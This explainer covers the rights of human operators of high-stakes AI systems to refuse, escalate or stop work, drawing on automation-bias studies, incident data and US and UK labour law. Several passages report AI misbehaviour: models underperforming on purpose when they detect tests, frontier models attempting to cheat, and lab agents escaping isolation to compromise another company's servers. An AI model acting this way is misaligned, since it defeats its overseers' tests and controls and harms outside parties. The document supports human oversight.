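# Refusal and escalation rights of human operators of high-stakes AI systems

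## What refusal, escalation and stop-work authority mean

Rights of refusal, escalation and stop-work allow people who work with a hazardous process to decline a task, to pass a concern to someone who must decide on it, or to halt the work. Railways, refineries and construction sites have long had such rules. The question now is whether people who work with artificial intelligence (AI) should have these rights where a mistake can cause someone to lose their health, income or life. An operator here is anyone who runs or supervises an AI system, or acts on its output, in daily work. The term excludes the managers who decide to use the system.

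Human operators of high-stakes AI systems work in a wide range of jobs. A nurse on a hospital ward receives an algorithm's alert that a patient may be developing a dangerous infection. A reviewer at a health insurer decides whether the insurer will keep paying for a patient's nursing home care beyond the number of days that software predicted the patient would need. A safety driver sits behind the wheel of an automated car, ready to take over. An engineer at an AI laboratory tests agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own using tools such as a browser or a command line.

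Operators of high-stakes AI systems see how the systems work in individual cases, often before anyone else does, and they usually answer to managers who want the work to continue. Each operator will eventually face a case that either they or the system should not handle. Their options then depend on which powers they hold.

### Three powers

Suppose the engineer sees one of her agents sending requests to an address outside the test environment. She can refuse to continue the run, which means declining to do the task herself. Her refusal doesn't bind anyone else, so the agents can keep working and a colleague can take over. She can also escalate, which means passing the concern to someone who must decide on it. The run continues until that person decides. If she has stop-work authority, she can halt the run for everyone without asking permission first.

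The "must" in the definition of escalation matters because a message to a group chat that nobody has to answer is only a report. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) makes proposals for a hypothetical US government project to build AI that matches or exceeds people in every cognitive field. She distinguishes channels for reporting a concern, which put leaders under little obligation to respond, from channels for resolving it. She would also let any member of the technical staff, however junior, halt a training run immediately and then take the matter up the chain of command. She notes that the right to refuse dangerous work under American law would not achieve this, because it would only excuse a contractor from their own duties while the project continued.

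California's safety rule for oil refineries, which the California Department of Industrial Relations publishes, separates the power to refuse a task from the powers to recommend and order a shutdown. Every employee, including contractors' staff, may refuse a task that could reasonably result in death or serious physical harm. Every employee may also recommend a partial or complete shutdown to the operator in charge of the unit, but only that operator, who must be qualified, may order one. Recommending a shutdown is close to escalation, though the clause does not itself require the operator in charge to reply. Employers must document recommendations and shutdowns, but the rule's list of records does not include refusals. In principle, workers on three consecutive shifts could refuse the same task without leaving any record of the pattern.

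Refusing a task is less drastic than walking off the job. *Health and Safety Rights for Workers*, a leaflet from California's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, advises workers to tell the supervisor about the hazard first, and to explain that they will keep working if the employer corrects it or gives them other, safe work.

The effect of a stop depends on how much "the activity" covers. When the safety driver brakes and takes the wheel, he ends the automated driving of one car, but if the fault is in the software, every other car in the fleet still has it. The nurse who sets aside an alert stops even less, because the algorithm keeps producing alerts for other patients. Such overrides are useful, and the European Union's AI Act provides for them in high-risk systems. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) reproduces the Act's wording, under which the person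 overseeing the system can decide not to use it in a particular situation, or can "disregard, override or reverse" its output. But an override corrects a single result without taking the operator off the task or halting anything for anyone else.

### Two grounds, and a third that belongs elsewhere

An operator needs a reason to use any of these powers. Two reasons that sound alike are "I am not competent to do this" and "nobody has shown that this system can do this".

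A competence limit is the boundary of the tasks that an operator has the training and qualifications to do. Suppose the nurse normally works on a surgical ward but covers a night on the cardiac unit, where an algorithm that monitors heart rhythms sends him alerts. Even if the algorithm is excellent, he cannot tell a good alert from a bad one, because he doesn't know what is normal for these patients. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that anyone who is to intervene needs both the understanding to recognise that action is needed and the control to take it. The nurse may well have the control, but he lacks the understanding, and a formal right to override the algorithm would not give it to him.

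*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) summarises Article 26 of the AI Act as requiring the employer that uses a high-risk system to assign oversight to competent and trained staff with sufficient authority. The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 at the earliest. Even once they apply, when a hospital puts the wrong nurse on a unit during a night shift, that nurse is the person who knows it.

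Demonstrated capability is what tests or records have shown a system can do reliably, as opposed to what its maker claims or its users assume. The tested range is the set of tasks and conditions that this evidence covers. If a company has tested an automated car only on dry roads and now sends it out in heavy snow, the safety driver can object that snow is outside the tested range, regardless of his own skill.

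The two grounds call for different powers. When the problem is the operator's competence, a refusal is usually enough, unless nobody better qualified is on shift to take over. When the problem is the system's capability, a refusal achieves very little, because the next driver gets the same car in the same snow. Only an escalation or a stop can challenge the decision to send the car out. An employer who grants only a right to refuse therefore protects the misplaced nurse but does almost nothing about cars being sent out in snow they can't handle.

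Both grounds can apply to the same file. Suppose the insurance reviewer's patient has two rare conditions that she has no training in treating, and nobody has checked the software's predictions on such patients. She would do well to raise both points. If she mentions only her own limits, the file will go to a specialist, who will see the same unchecked prediction and may be more confident in dealing with it.

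Operators may also refuse on grounds of conscience. A reviewer might hold that no software, however accurate, should have any part in deciding how long a sick person gets care. An engineer might decline to test agents meant for military use. One way to identify such an objection is to ask what would resolve it. More training can resolve doubts about an operator's competence, and a good trial can resolve doubts about a system's capability, but neither would satisfy someone who thinks the work is wrong even when qualified people do it with a proven system. A conscientious refusal may deserve protection for its own reasons, but it gives colleagues no new information about whether the system is safe, so by itself it is a poor basis for halting everyone else's work. People can have both kinds of objection. A reviewer who dislikes the software on principle may also be right that nobody has tested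 it on patients like this one, and her employer can check that claim whatever it thinks of her principles.

### Four questions about any stop

Oren Perez (2026), a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, argues in *The Law of Stop* that people who talk of "kill switches" mistake a device for an institution. A button determines only what someone can physically halt. Perez asks four questions about any arrangement for stopping: what can technically be interrupted, who may interrupt it, what evidence suffices, and whose knowledge counts. The third concerns "epistemic triggers", the observations or levels of evidence that entitle or oblige someone to stop. The fourth concerns "epistemic standing", which is whether the institution will listen to the person who made the observation. His analysis of 1,213 incidents of AI harm, coded by two language models, found no stop in roughly 80% of them.

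He works through the questions for an escalator, a process plant such as a refinery, a railway, and agentic AI.

| | What can be interrupted | Who may interrupt it | What evidence suffices | Whose knowledge counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escalator | The whole machine, at once and in general safely | Anyone present | A hazard in plain view | Anyone's |
| Process plant | The process, in stages; an abrupt halt is itself dangerous | Qualified operators; regulators and courts by order | Thresholds that standards and licences fix in advance | Certified experts and officials |
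| Railway | Trains on a shared network, with coordination | Passengers can raise an alarm; drivers and controllers can start a stop and also check passengers' alarms | Triggers for each role, written in rulebooks | Passengers' and staff's |
| Agentic AI | Parts of the system; effects elsewhere persist | Developer, user organisation and infrastructure firm each for a part, nobody for the whole | Largely the firm's own judgement | Scattered among developer, user organisation and individual users |

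At a refinery, a sensible rule might let everybody refuse but only a few people order a shutdown. A running plant holds material under heat and pressure, and someone who closes the wrong valve in a hurry can cause the release that the shutdown was meant to prevent. Who should have the authority to stop a system therefore depends partly on how safely it can be stopped. There is much less reason to restrict that authority when stopping is safe and causes little loss, as with an escalator.

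The same alarm handle on a train can let a passenger stop the train or only escalate to the driver. Perez explains that on current carriages, an alarm set off at a platform applies the brakes. Between stations, it sends a message to the driver, who decides whether to stop there or carry on to the next platform, where people can get out safely. The passenger may not know which of these the handle will do. In 2013, at Holland Park station in London, smoke filled a carriage and passengers pulled the alarm, but nobody told them that it had got through. About thirteen passengers, including children, climbed out onto the track.

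Perez writes mostly about regulators, courts and firms, but his questions also apply to a single workplace, and they show that the four operators lack different things. The safety driver has a brake and nearly undisputed authority to use it. The insurance reviewer can interrupt her own part of the work by leaving a file unsigned, but it is unclear whether her employer will let her. It is unclear whether the engineer even has the technical means to interrupt the work, because halting an agent does not recall the messages it has already sent or cancel the orders it has already placed.

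### Poorly characterised capability

A system has poorly characterised capability when nobody knows well where its reliable performance ends. A system can perform poorly and still be well characterised. If a hospital knows that an infection alert misses most cases in children, it can write "adults only" in the instructions, and the nurse knows which patients the alert is for. The alert is poorly characterised if it works well in the trial but nobody can say how it will perform in children, after the laboratory changes its blood test, or next year.

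The causes differ between systems. The nurse's algorithm may become less reliable with age, since Gaube and colleagues point out that drift can degrade a model's performance over time. The engineer's agents may behave in ways that testing did not reveal. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that new capabilities can surprise a model's developers, and that a model may be able to tell a test from real use and underperform on purpose. Perez cites a July 2026 report in which the UK AI Security Institute found that every frontier model it tested attempted to cheat. If the system can distort the test, the tested range is in doubt. Rare failures also take a great many trials to show up.

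This affects evidence first. In a refinery, engineers have worked out beforehand what pressure is too high, so operators can compare the instrument reading with that figure. Operators can still misinterpret an alarm. At DuPont's La Porte plant in Texas in 2014, control-room staff attributed high-pressure alarms to a familiar condensate problem when the cause was a toxic chemical, and four workers died. With a poorly characterised system, there is often no such figure. An operator who sees something odd cannot tell whether it is an ordinary error of the kind the tests predicted or a sign that the system has left the range where the tests are informative. A lack of incidents does not settle the matter either. Perez discusses the argument that a more capable system might misbehave only in ways nobody would detect, in which case a lack of incidents would stop being evidence of safety. That worry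 is still speculative, and it applies far more to the engineer's agents than to the nurse's alerts.

Deciding whose knowledge should count is harder because different parties know different things. The developer designs the tests and holds the results, but also has a financial and reputational interest in the system's continued use. The hospital or insurer sees what happens in practice but, as Perez observes, cannot inspect the model. He recounts an incident of July 2026 in which the party that acted knew nothing about the system. During an internal test at OpenAI, about 1,200 agents that the company meant to keep isolated from one another found a way to communicate and reached the open internet. About 700 of them compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced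 it to its own agents four days later. One incident is limited evidence, and an intrusion into one's own servers is an unusually clear trigger. Still, if only people who understood the agents had been allowed to decide, Hugging Face would have had to wait.

The capability ground partly avoids this problem. A nurse or driver can rarely support the claim that a system is dangerous, but they can check the record for evidence that it works in their setting without understanding the model. Taken literally, though, this ground would justify stopping nearly everything, because no patient is exactly like the patients in the trial and no road is exactly like the test road. Somebody has to judge which differences matter, and that still takes expertise in both the work and the system.

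Operators also need access to the system's testing records, which they often lack. Perez cites an index of thirty deployed AI agents, which found that the developers of twenty-five had disclosed no results of internal safety testing. The AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to compile testing documentation and give it to a regulator on a reasoned request. Perez proposes that organisations using the system should also have access to it.

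## Whether operators should have an explicit right

Most operators can already complain to a supervisor, and many can quietly disregard a system's output. With an explicit right, the employer also writes down who may refuse, escalate or stop, and on what grounds, and commits to not punishing people who do so in good faith.

The argument for an explicit right has three premises, each of which needs qualifying. Operators can see trouble early and recognise it, though they also miss a great deal. Employers hold operators responsible for the outcome, so operators ought to have the authority to change it, but employers could reduce that responsibility instead. When nobody in particular has the authority to stop a system, it usually keeps running, although the evidence for this is mostly about courts, regulators and companies rather than people on shift. The argument still holds up fairly well,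 but it supports refusal and escalation more firmly than a general power to stop.

### Whether operators recognise trouble

The best field evidence comes from a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where workers take calls alleging abuse or neglect and decide which to "screen in", or send for investigation. In August 2016, the county gave them a tool that turns administrative records into a risk score from 1 to 20. If the score for a child's risk of later being removed from home was 18 or higher, the tool marked the case as a mandatory screen-in, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to leave it uninvestigated.

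A fault in the tool made some database queries return zeros for families who did have records, so workers sometimes saw the wrong score. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) calculated what the scores should have been and compared them with what workers did in a dataset of 11,802 referrals. Running this as an experiment would be unethical because it would mean giving false risk scores to people who decide whether to check on a child.

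Workers' decisions matched the correct scores better than they matched the scores on their screens. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers screened in almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, and around 30% of the rest. The investigations suggest that they were right to do so, because more than half of the cases they screened in whose scores were too low led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the others in that range. Workers did less well when the score was too high. They screened in 57% of the cases the tool had wrongly marked as mandatory, compared with 66% of all cases with that mark.

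The hotline's workers did respond to the tool, although their decisions would also have matched the correct scores better than the faulty ones if they had ignored it. Before the tool arrived, they screened in 58% of the cases that would have qualified as mandatory, and afterwards 71%. They seem to have used the score as one piece of information among several. De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that workers still had the call itself and the underlying records, and that they had learned the job before there was a score. It is not known whether people who start the job with the tool in place would do as well.

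The workers corrected individual cases but don't seem to have realized that the tool was broken. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that workers might have detected the fault if the tool had displayed the inputs behind each score, which implies that they did not. Each override protected one child but left the fault in place for the next call. If workers had also been required to report scores that looked badly wrong to someone who had to investigate, that person might have seen that the same inputs kept coming back as zero. The hotline is therefore good evidence that operators can override well, and also a reason to give them a right to escalate.

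Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong, looks worse in controlled experiments. Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods asked 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses to review ten patient cases each and rate their concern about each patient from 0 to 10. According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), accurate AI predictions improved participants' performance by 50% to 60%, but when the algorithm was most wrong, performance fell by more than 100%. All participants could see the patient's vital signs and lab results. Some also saw notes highlighting relevant data, but these made little difference, even when they didn't support the prediction.

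Training does not remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six suggestions. Those doctors scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the others, and the gap was 14 percentage points after adjustment. About 70% of participants consulted the chatbot, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Because every participant had taken the course, the trial could not measure whether it helped.

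Experience seems to protect people only partly from following wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

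It isn't clear how to reconcile these results with those from the hotline. They may differ partly because the hotline workers had information the tool lacked, above all the call, whereas the radiologists had only the image that the AI had supposedly rated. Another possible reason, which may matter less, is that people in experiments have little reason to check. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias in nine studies and none in four, and all four had tested experts on tasks that fitted their own work, though the radiologists were also experts doing a familiar task.

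The size of the effect also varies. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public and found automation bias at a rate of 9.0% in one sample and 3.9% in the other. The experiment counted only cases where people switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice. It did not test whether people notice a problem when the AI gives no warning, as the nurse must when an infection alert does not go off. Some field evidence is reassuring but indirect. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real patients, found no detectable sign that doctors had copied the chatbot's assessments into their notes, but this doesn't show that they would have caught its mistakes.

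Operators recognise some problems and miss many, and their working conditions affect how well they do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort. An employer who requires a long form for every refusal should therefore expect fewer refusals, including fewer justified ones. Showing operators how reliable the AI is may help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial with 72 doctors in which half of ChatGPT-5.1's suggestions contained planted errors. Some of the doctors also saw the chatbot's benchmark accuracy and a traffic-light rating for each suggestion. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest, with a wide uncertainty range (1.4 to 13.9 points). Three language models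 produced the ratings, so the ratings would be least useful where all the models missed the same error.

These experiments all test whether people notice that a particular output is wrong, but an operator can have grounds to object without noticing an error. The safety driver can object to driving in snow because the car hasn't been tested in it, and the misplaced nurse can object because he knows he can't judge the alerts. Automation bias therefore weakens the case for a right based on "this looks wrong to me" much more than the case for a right based on written limits. It still weakens the second case somewhat, because someone who trusts a system too much may not think to check the limits.

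### Responsibility and authority

Suppose the insurance reviewer signs a letter that ends payment for a patient's nursing home care on the date the software predicted. Her employer expects her to stick to that date, but because she signed the letter, she is the obvious person to blame if the patient comes to harm.

Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, apply to AI a rule that they credit to Flemisch and colleagues. A person's ability to control a system should be at least as great as their authority over it, and their authority should be at least as great as their responsibility for it:

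ability ≥ authority ≥ responsibility

Ability here includes skill, information, tools and time. The insurance reviewer has more responsibility than authority. The safety driver may brake whenever he likes, but if the car alerts him only at the last second, he doesn't have the ability to use that authority. An explicit right would give the reviewer the authority she lacks, but it wouldn't give the driver more time to react.

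*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, describes what happens when organisations ignore this mismatch. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that in a highly automated system, the nearest human operator can take the blame for a failure they had little control over, and that this protects the technology's reputation. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The operators received much of the blame for it, although they misread the state of the reactor partly because a light on the control panel led them to believe that a valve had closed when it was stuck open.

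The reason to give operators more authority, instead of less responsibility, is that they sometimes notice problems nobody else is in a position to notice. Fairness alone doesn't justify a right to stop the system. It would be unfair to hold people responsible for things they cannot change, but an employer could avoid that unfairness by taking the responsibility away. A hospital could tell its nurses that the managers who bought an algorithm will answer for its mistakes. That would protect the nurses, but it wouldn't help the patients unless the managers then changed something.

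A new right could also worsen the problem Elish describes. After an accident, a company can point out that the safety driver was free to stop and didn't, even if he had only two seconds to decide and no record of what the car had been tested on. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues warn that people can't act on their responsibility if they have final authority but not the ability to exercise it. An employer who grants the right should therefore say in the same document that failing to stop counts against operators only if they had the training, information and time to recognize that they should stop.

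### What happens when nobody has the authority

Perez's coding of incidents is the main evidence that harmful systems keep running when nobody has the authority to stop them. He took 1,400 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms, and removed 187 in which AI was incidental. In 972 of the remaining 1,213 incidents, he found no stop. He did not count a withdrawal as a stop if the harm was already complete. In 2016, for example, a security robot at a Silicon Valley shopping mall ran into a small child and continued its patrol. The mall took its robots off patrol within days, but Perez coded the incident as having no stop.

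In the 241 cases where something did stop the system, it was usually an institution:

- a private decision, such as a developer withdrawing its product, in 76 cases
- an order from a regulator or government in 58
- a court order in 41
- a cut-off by a platform or cloud provider in 34
- an automatic cut-off inside the system in 32.

Perez also asked what could have stopped the other 972 cases. He judged that a way to stop them existed but went unused in 340, and was possible but did not exist in 632. For those 632, he recorded whether the missing element was legal or institutional authority, or technology that had not yet been built.

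| | Authority missing | Technology missing |
|---|---|---|
| **By type of harm** | | |
| Economic | 128 | 11 |
| Societal | 129 | 14 |
| Informational | 236 | 50 |
| Physical | 13 | 51 |
| **By autonomy of the system** | | |
| Gives output only | 467 | 71 |
| Assists a human decision | 34 | 25 |
| Acts over several steps with little supervision | 5 | 30 |

If these numbers are roughly right, the insurance reviewer mostly lacks permission, while the safety driver and the AI laboratory's engineer are more likely to lack a working way to stop the system. A right to stop would do little for the driver and the engineer until someone builds a way to use it.

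The table is much less reliable than the overall no-stop rate. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently did the first round of coding. Their codes for what had stopped the system matched in about 80% of incidents, but their codes for whether a stop was feasible matched in only about 60%. Perez settled the disagreements under rules he had fixed in advance. He also re-examined 24 incidents on which the codes had matched, choosing mostly hard ones, and changed five. There is no measure of agreement for the split between authority and technology. Perez counted harms from deepfakes and similar content as gaps in authority, which tilts the split that way, although he accepts that reliable screening of such content isn't technically feasible. The database covers things that went wrong, so it will also contain few of the stops that worked without drawing attention.

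The no-stop rate holds up when Perez limits the analysis to incidents on which both models agreed. It is still weak evidence about operators in particular, because the authority he coded as missing could belong to a court, a regulator, a platform or a developer, and many deepfake cases have no workplace operator at all. The coding also doesn't show that assigning authority would have produced more stops, since nobody used the stop in any of the 340 cases where one was available.

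Giving authority to everyone may be part of that problem. On 27 February 2026, a man fell and got caught at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station in Somerville, Massachusetts. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, though any of them could have. A transit employee eventually stopped the escalator, and the man died ten days later. One case proves little, but it is a reason to name particular people who must act, in addition to allowing everyone to act. People also stay silent for other reasons, including fear of their managers.

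### Objections

Operators will sometimes stop systems that are working properly. De-Arteaga and colleagues recount earlier studies in which people who saw an algorithm make a mistake often abandoned it, even when the evidence showed that it was more accurate than they were. A ward that switches off its infection alert after two false alarms may miss the next real infection. This risk is a serious objection to an unrestricted right to halt systems, but a much weaker one to refusal and escalation, which leave the system running while somebody checks. How many false stops are acceptable depends on how much harm each one causes and how often the problem is real.

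Workers might also use the right as leverage in a dispute over pay or staffing. The capability ground makes this easier, because a determined group could find an untested condition every day. The best reply is to tie the right to limits that the employer has written down beforehand. If those limits restrict the car to dry roads and it is snowing, the driver's motive doesn't matter much, because the employer can check the weather. If the objection concerns something the written limits don't cover, the driver can still escalate. Employers should be able to discipline people who invent a hazard, but not people who turn out to be wrong about one, because otherwise the right would protect only people who are certain.

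Someone could also stop a system deliberately to cause harm. A resentful employee, or an outsider with a stolen password, could shut down a hospital's monitoring when patients most need it. Employers can reduce this risk by checking who gives the order, limiting how much one person can halt, and alerting a second person at once. These measures aren't foolproof, but someone with such access can often do damage in other ways, and a recorded stop is easier to notice and undo than a quiet change to a setting. The risk of sabotage is a reason to restrict large shutdowns, but it has little relevance to a nurse's right to refuse a task.

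A well-meant stop can also hurt people who depend on the service. Perez recounts how, in July 2013, a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil stood on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. The locomotive caught fire, and firefighters shut it down, following railway instructions. But the engine had been supplying the air brakes, and the engineer had set too few hand brakes to hold the train without them. The train rolled into the town and killed forty-seven people. A stop can affect far more people than anyone intended. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, and the company withdrew them from everyone because it couldn't sort users by nationality.

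These cases call for a safe state, defined in advance, in which the halted system does no further harm. For the insurer, payments could continue while a person reviews the file, so the reviewer could stop the software without cutting off any patient. Where nobody has found a safe state, as may be true of some hospital systems, operators should have a quick route to someone who can weigh the risks of stopping and of continuing, and only trained people should be able to order a full shutdown.

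Some systems act too fast for a person to intervene. No engineer can read and approve every command from several hundred agents, and a driver cannot react to a warning that comes half a second before a crash. In these cases an automatic cut-off has to stop the system. People can still decide whether to start a run, whether to continue it after the first strange result, and whether to send the rest of the fleet out the next day. An explicit right is useful for these slower decisions, as long as the employer doesn't also present operators as the safeguard against failures too fast for them to stop.

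Ben Green's objection is harder to answer. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies and argued that people are mostly unable to do the checking these policies expect of them. He also argued that the policies cause harm, because having a human present makes it easier for a government to justify an algorithm it should not use and to shift the blame when it fails. A manager could use a right to stop in the same way, defending a poorly tested system by saying that any member of staff is free to halt it.

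The experiments on automation bias give Green considerable support. The hotline shows that human checks are not always nominal, but its workers had advantages that many operators lack. The best reply to Green is that a right to refuse, unlike a duty to oversee, lets operators decline to be the nominal check. A nurse who says "I can't tell whether these alerts are right, and nobody on this shift can" has told the hospital that its oversight doesn't work. Without the right, he would probably have to keep acknowledging the alerts, and the records would show a human in charge even though nobody on the shift could judge them.

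That reply fails where operators don't realise how little they can judge. They will rarely stop anything, and managers may treat the lack of stops as evidence that the system is safe. Green would require agencies to show that their proposed human oversight works before they adopt an algorithm. Morey, Rayo and Woods propose testing this by evaluating people and the algorithm together, on cases the algorithm handles well, moderately well and badly. An employer can grant the right to refuse and escalate before running such a test, but it shouldn't count its operators as a safeguard until they have passed one.

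## What safety and labour law already lets a worker refuse

In the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada, the law protects some workers who refuse a dangerous task, whatever their employer's rules are. Legislators wrote these laws for workers who might fall, suffocate or lose a hand. Operators of AI systems are rarely in that kind of danger. The people at risk are more often patients, road users or strangers whose computers an AI agent breaks into, and most of these laws give little protection to a worker who refuses because of a danger to someone else.

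Suppose a manager at an AI laboratory tells an engineer to start a run of several hundred agents. Nobody has checked whether the agents can get out of the test environment. If they can, they may attack other organisations, as OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. The run would not put the engineer herself in physical danger. She refuses to start it, and the manager fires her.

### The American rule on serious danger

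The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 forbids American employers to punish workers for using their rights under the Act. A Labor Department regulation, 29 CFR 1977.12(b)(2), counts a narrow right to refuse work among them. Garrahan (2016), in *Clarification of the Work Refusal Standard under 29 CFR 1977.12(b)(2)*, a memo to investigators at the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), breaks the regulation into five conditions, and a worker must meet all of them:

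- The worker reasonably fears death or serious injury.
- The refusal is in good faith.
- The worker has no reasonable alternative, such as a different task or a safer way of doing the same one.
- There is too little time to remove the danger through the usual enforcement channels, which in practice means calling OSHA.
- Where possible, the worker has asked the employer to correct the danger, and the employer has not done so.

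The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously upheld the regulation in *Whirlpool Corp. v. Marshall* (1980). Maintenance workers at an appliance factory in Ohio had to clear fallen parts from a wire-mesh screen about 20 feet above the floor. Several had fallen partly through it, and on 28 June 1974 one fell to his death. Two of his colleagues, Virgil Deemer and Thomas Cornwell, complained to the maintenance superintendent and then to the safety director, and Deemer called OSHA. The next night, their foreman ordered them onto an old section of the screen. They refused, lost six hours' pay and received written reprimands.

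Deemer and Cornwell had an unusually strong case. A man had died twelve days earlier, they had already complained twice, and the foreman's order seems to have broken the company's own new rule against stepping on the screen. Even so, the Court described their right narrowly, as one that let them stay off the screen but gave them no power to make the company repair it or to clear other people from the area. Workers who rely on the regulation also risk losing their jobs if a court later decides they acted unreasonably or in bad faith. The Court left open whether the two men should get their six hours' pay.

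The engineer fails the first condition because the regulation covers only workers who would themselves be exposed to death or serious injury, and the number of outsiders the agents might harm doesn't matter. She would probably also have trouble meeting the fourth condition if her manager had announced the run a week in advance, although OSHA could do little about a danger to another company's servers.

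The regulation can help with the competence ground when the work is physically dangerous. In one of Garrahan's examples, a labourer refused his employer's instruction to use a forklift that he said he had never learned to drive, and was fired about ten minutes later. OSHA dismissed his complaint because he hadn't called the agency first. Garrahan corrects this in the memo, writing that investigators should have asked whether the labourer had time to call. Such mistakes seem to have been fairly common. About 22% of the cases that came before two internal review bodies in the 2014 financial year involved a possible misapplication of the refusal rule. OSHA closed 165 complaints that year, and 138 the next, on the basis that the refusal was unprotected. These figures do not show how many refusals succeeded.

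A separate federal rule, reproduced in LegalFix's *§ 708.6*, explicitly justifies a refusal when an employee lacks the training or skills to take part safely. The rule is part of the Energy Department's protections for its contractors' employees. It also covers a substantial risk of a serious accident or injury, without saying that the victim must be the employee. An engineer working for a contractor at one of the department's national laboratories might therefore be better placed to refuse than one at a private AI company.

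American law protects some workers who refuse work because it endangers the public, but only industry by industry. According to OSHA's *Protection for Refusal to Perform Tasks*, commercial drivers may refuse to operate a vehicle if its condition makes them reasonably fear serious injury to themselves or the public. They must first have asked the employer to fix the problem. Seamen have a similar right. A safety driver in an automated lorry could probably use this rule if the lorry's sensors were failing. His case would be weaker if his only objection was that nobody had tested the lorry in snow, because he would need to show that a reasonable person would see a real danger of an accident.

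### Refusing together

Section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act protects employees who act together for "mutual aid or protection", whether or not they have a union. In *NLRB v. Washington Aluminum* (1962), seven workers walked out of a bitterly cold machine shop after its furnace broke down. The Supreme Court held that the employer could not fire them for walking out, whether or not their decision was reasonable. This protection is much more generous than OSHA's regulation, since the workers did not need to show a danger of death or serious injury.

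The engineer would need to act with at least one colleague or on behalf of a group, and she must not be a supervisor, because the Act excludes supervisors. Section 7 also protects employees only when they act over their own interests as employees, which is harder to show. A group of engineers could say that they object to taking the blame for a run that nobody has made safe, which is at least partly a complaint about their working conditions. If they object only because the agents might harm strangers, the employer can argue that the dispute is about how it develops its product. Even when a walkout is protected, the employer may usually hire permanent replacements, though it may not fire the strikers.

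Workers can also lose this protection if their union's contract includes a promise not to strike. They then generally need the exception in section 502 of the Labor Management Relations Act, under which stopping work in good faith because of "abnormally dangerous conditions" is not a strike. In *Gateway Coal Co. v. Mine Workers* (1974), the U.S. Supreme Court decided how much evidence that exception requires.

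In April 1971, a ventilation structure collapsed at the Gateway mine in Pennsylvania, and airflow in one section fell from its normal 28,000 cubic feet per minute to 11,000. Low airflow lets coal dust and flammable gas build up. Three foremen had recorded no reduction in the safety log. The company repaired the damage and suspended the foremen, but later brought two of them back while criminal charges were still pending. Miners on all three shifts walked out. Their union refused to arbitrate the dispute, and the company sued to end the strike.

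The court of appeals had sided with the miners, reasoning that an honest fear of danger was enough. The Supreme Court reversed, requiring "ascertainable, objective evidence" of an abnormally dangerous condition. It said that a general doubt about supervisors' competence and integrity was not enough, because otherwise anyone who thought a colleague incompetent could walk out until the employer removed that colleague. Justice Douglas dissented, pointing out that the miners had specific grounds for doubt. The foremen did not contest the charges of falsifying records, and workers had complained a year earlier that supervisors at the mine were not testing for gas.

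The engineer's problem is very close to the miners'. The miners could prove that the safety checks were unreliable, but by the time of the strike they could not prove that the air was dangerous. The engineer can prove that nobody has tested whether the agents can escape, but this doesn't show that they will. Under the *Gateway Coal* standard, a missing or false safety check is at best weak evidence of danger, though it is a very good reason to want another check.

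The trial court had handled this problem better than the standard suggests. It ordered the miners back to work on condition that the company suspend the two foremen until an arbitrator ruled. This kept the foremen out of the mine without anyone first having to prove that they were dangerous. The arbitrator later let them return. An AI laboratory could similarly postpone the disputed run while someone tests the containment.

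### Steps to protect other people

British law comes closer to covering the engineer. Under section 44 of the Employment Rights Act 1996, workers who reasonably believe they face "serious and imminent" danger may leave the workplace, or refuse to return while the danger lasts, if they could not reasonably be expected to avert it. The section also protects workers who take "appropriate steps" to protect themselves or "other persons" from danger they reasonably believe is serious and imminent. The engineer would need section 100, which gives employees matching protection against dismissal.

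The leading case on "other persons" is *Masiak v City Restaurants* (1999), in which a chef had refused to cook chicken that he believed was unfit to eat. The danger was to the restaurant's customers, and the Employment Appeal Tribunal held that the phrase covers members of the public as well as fellow workers. The engineer is in much the same position as the chef, since neither is personally in danger.

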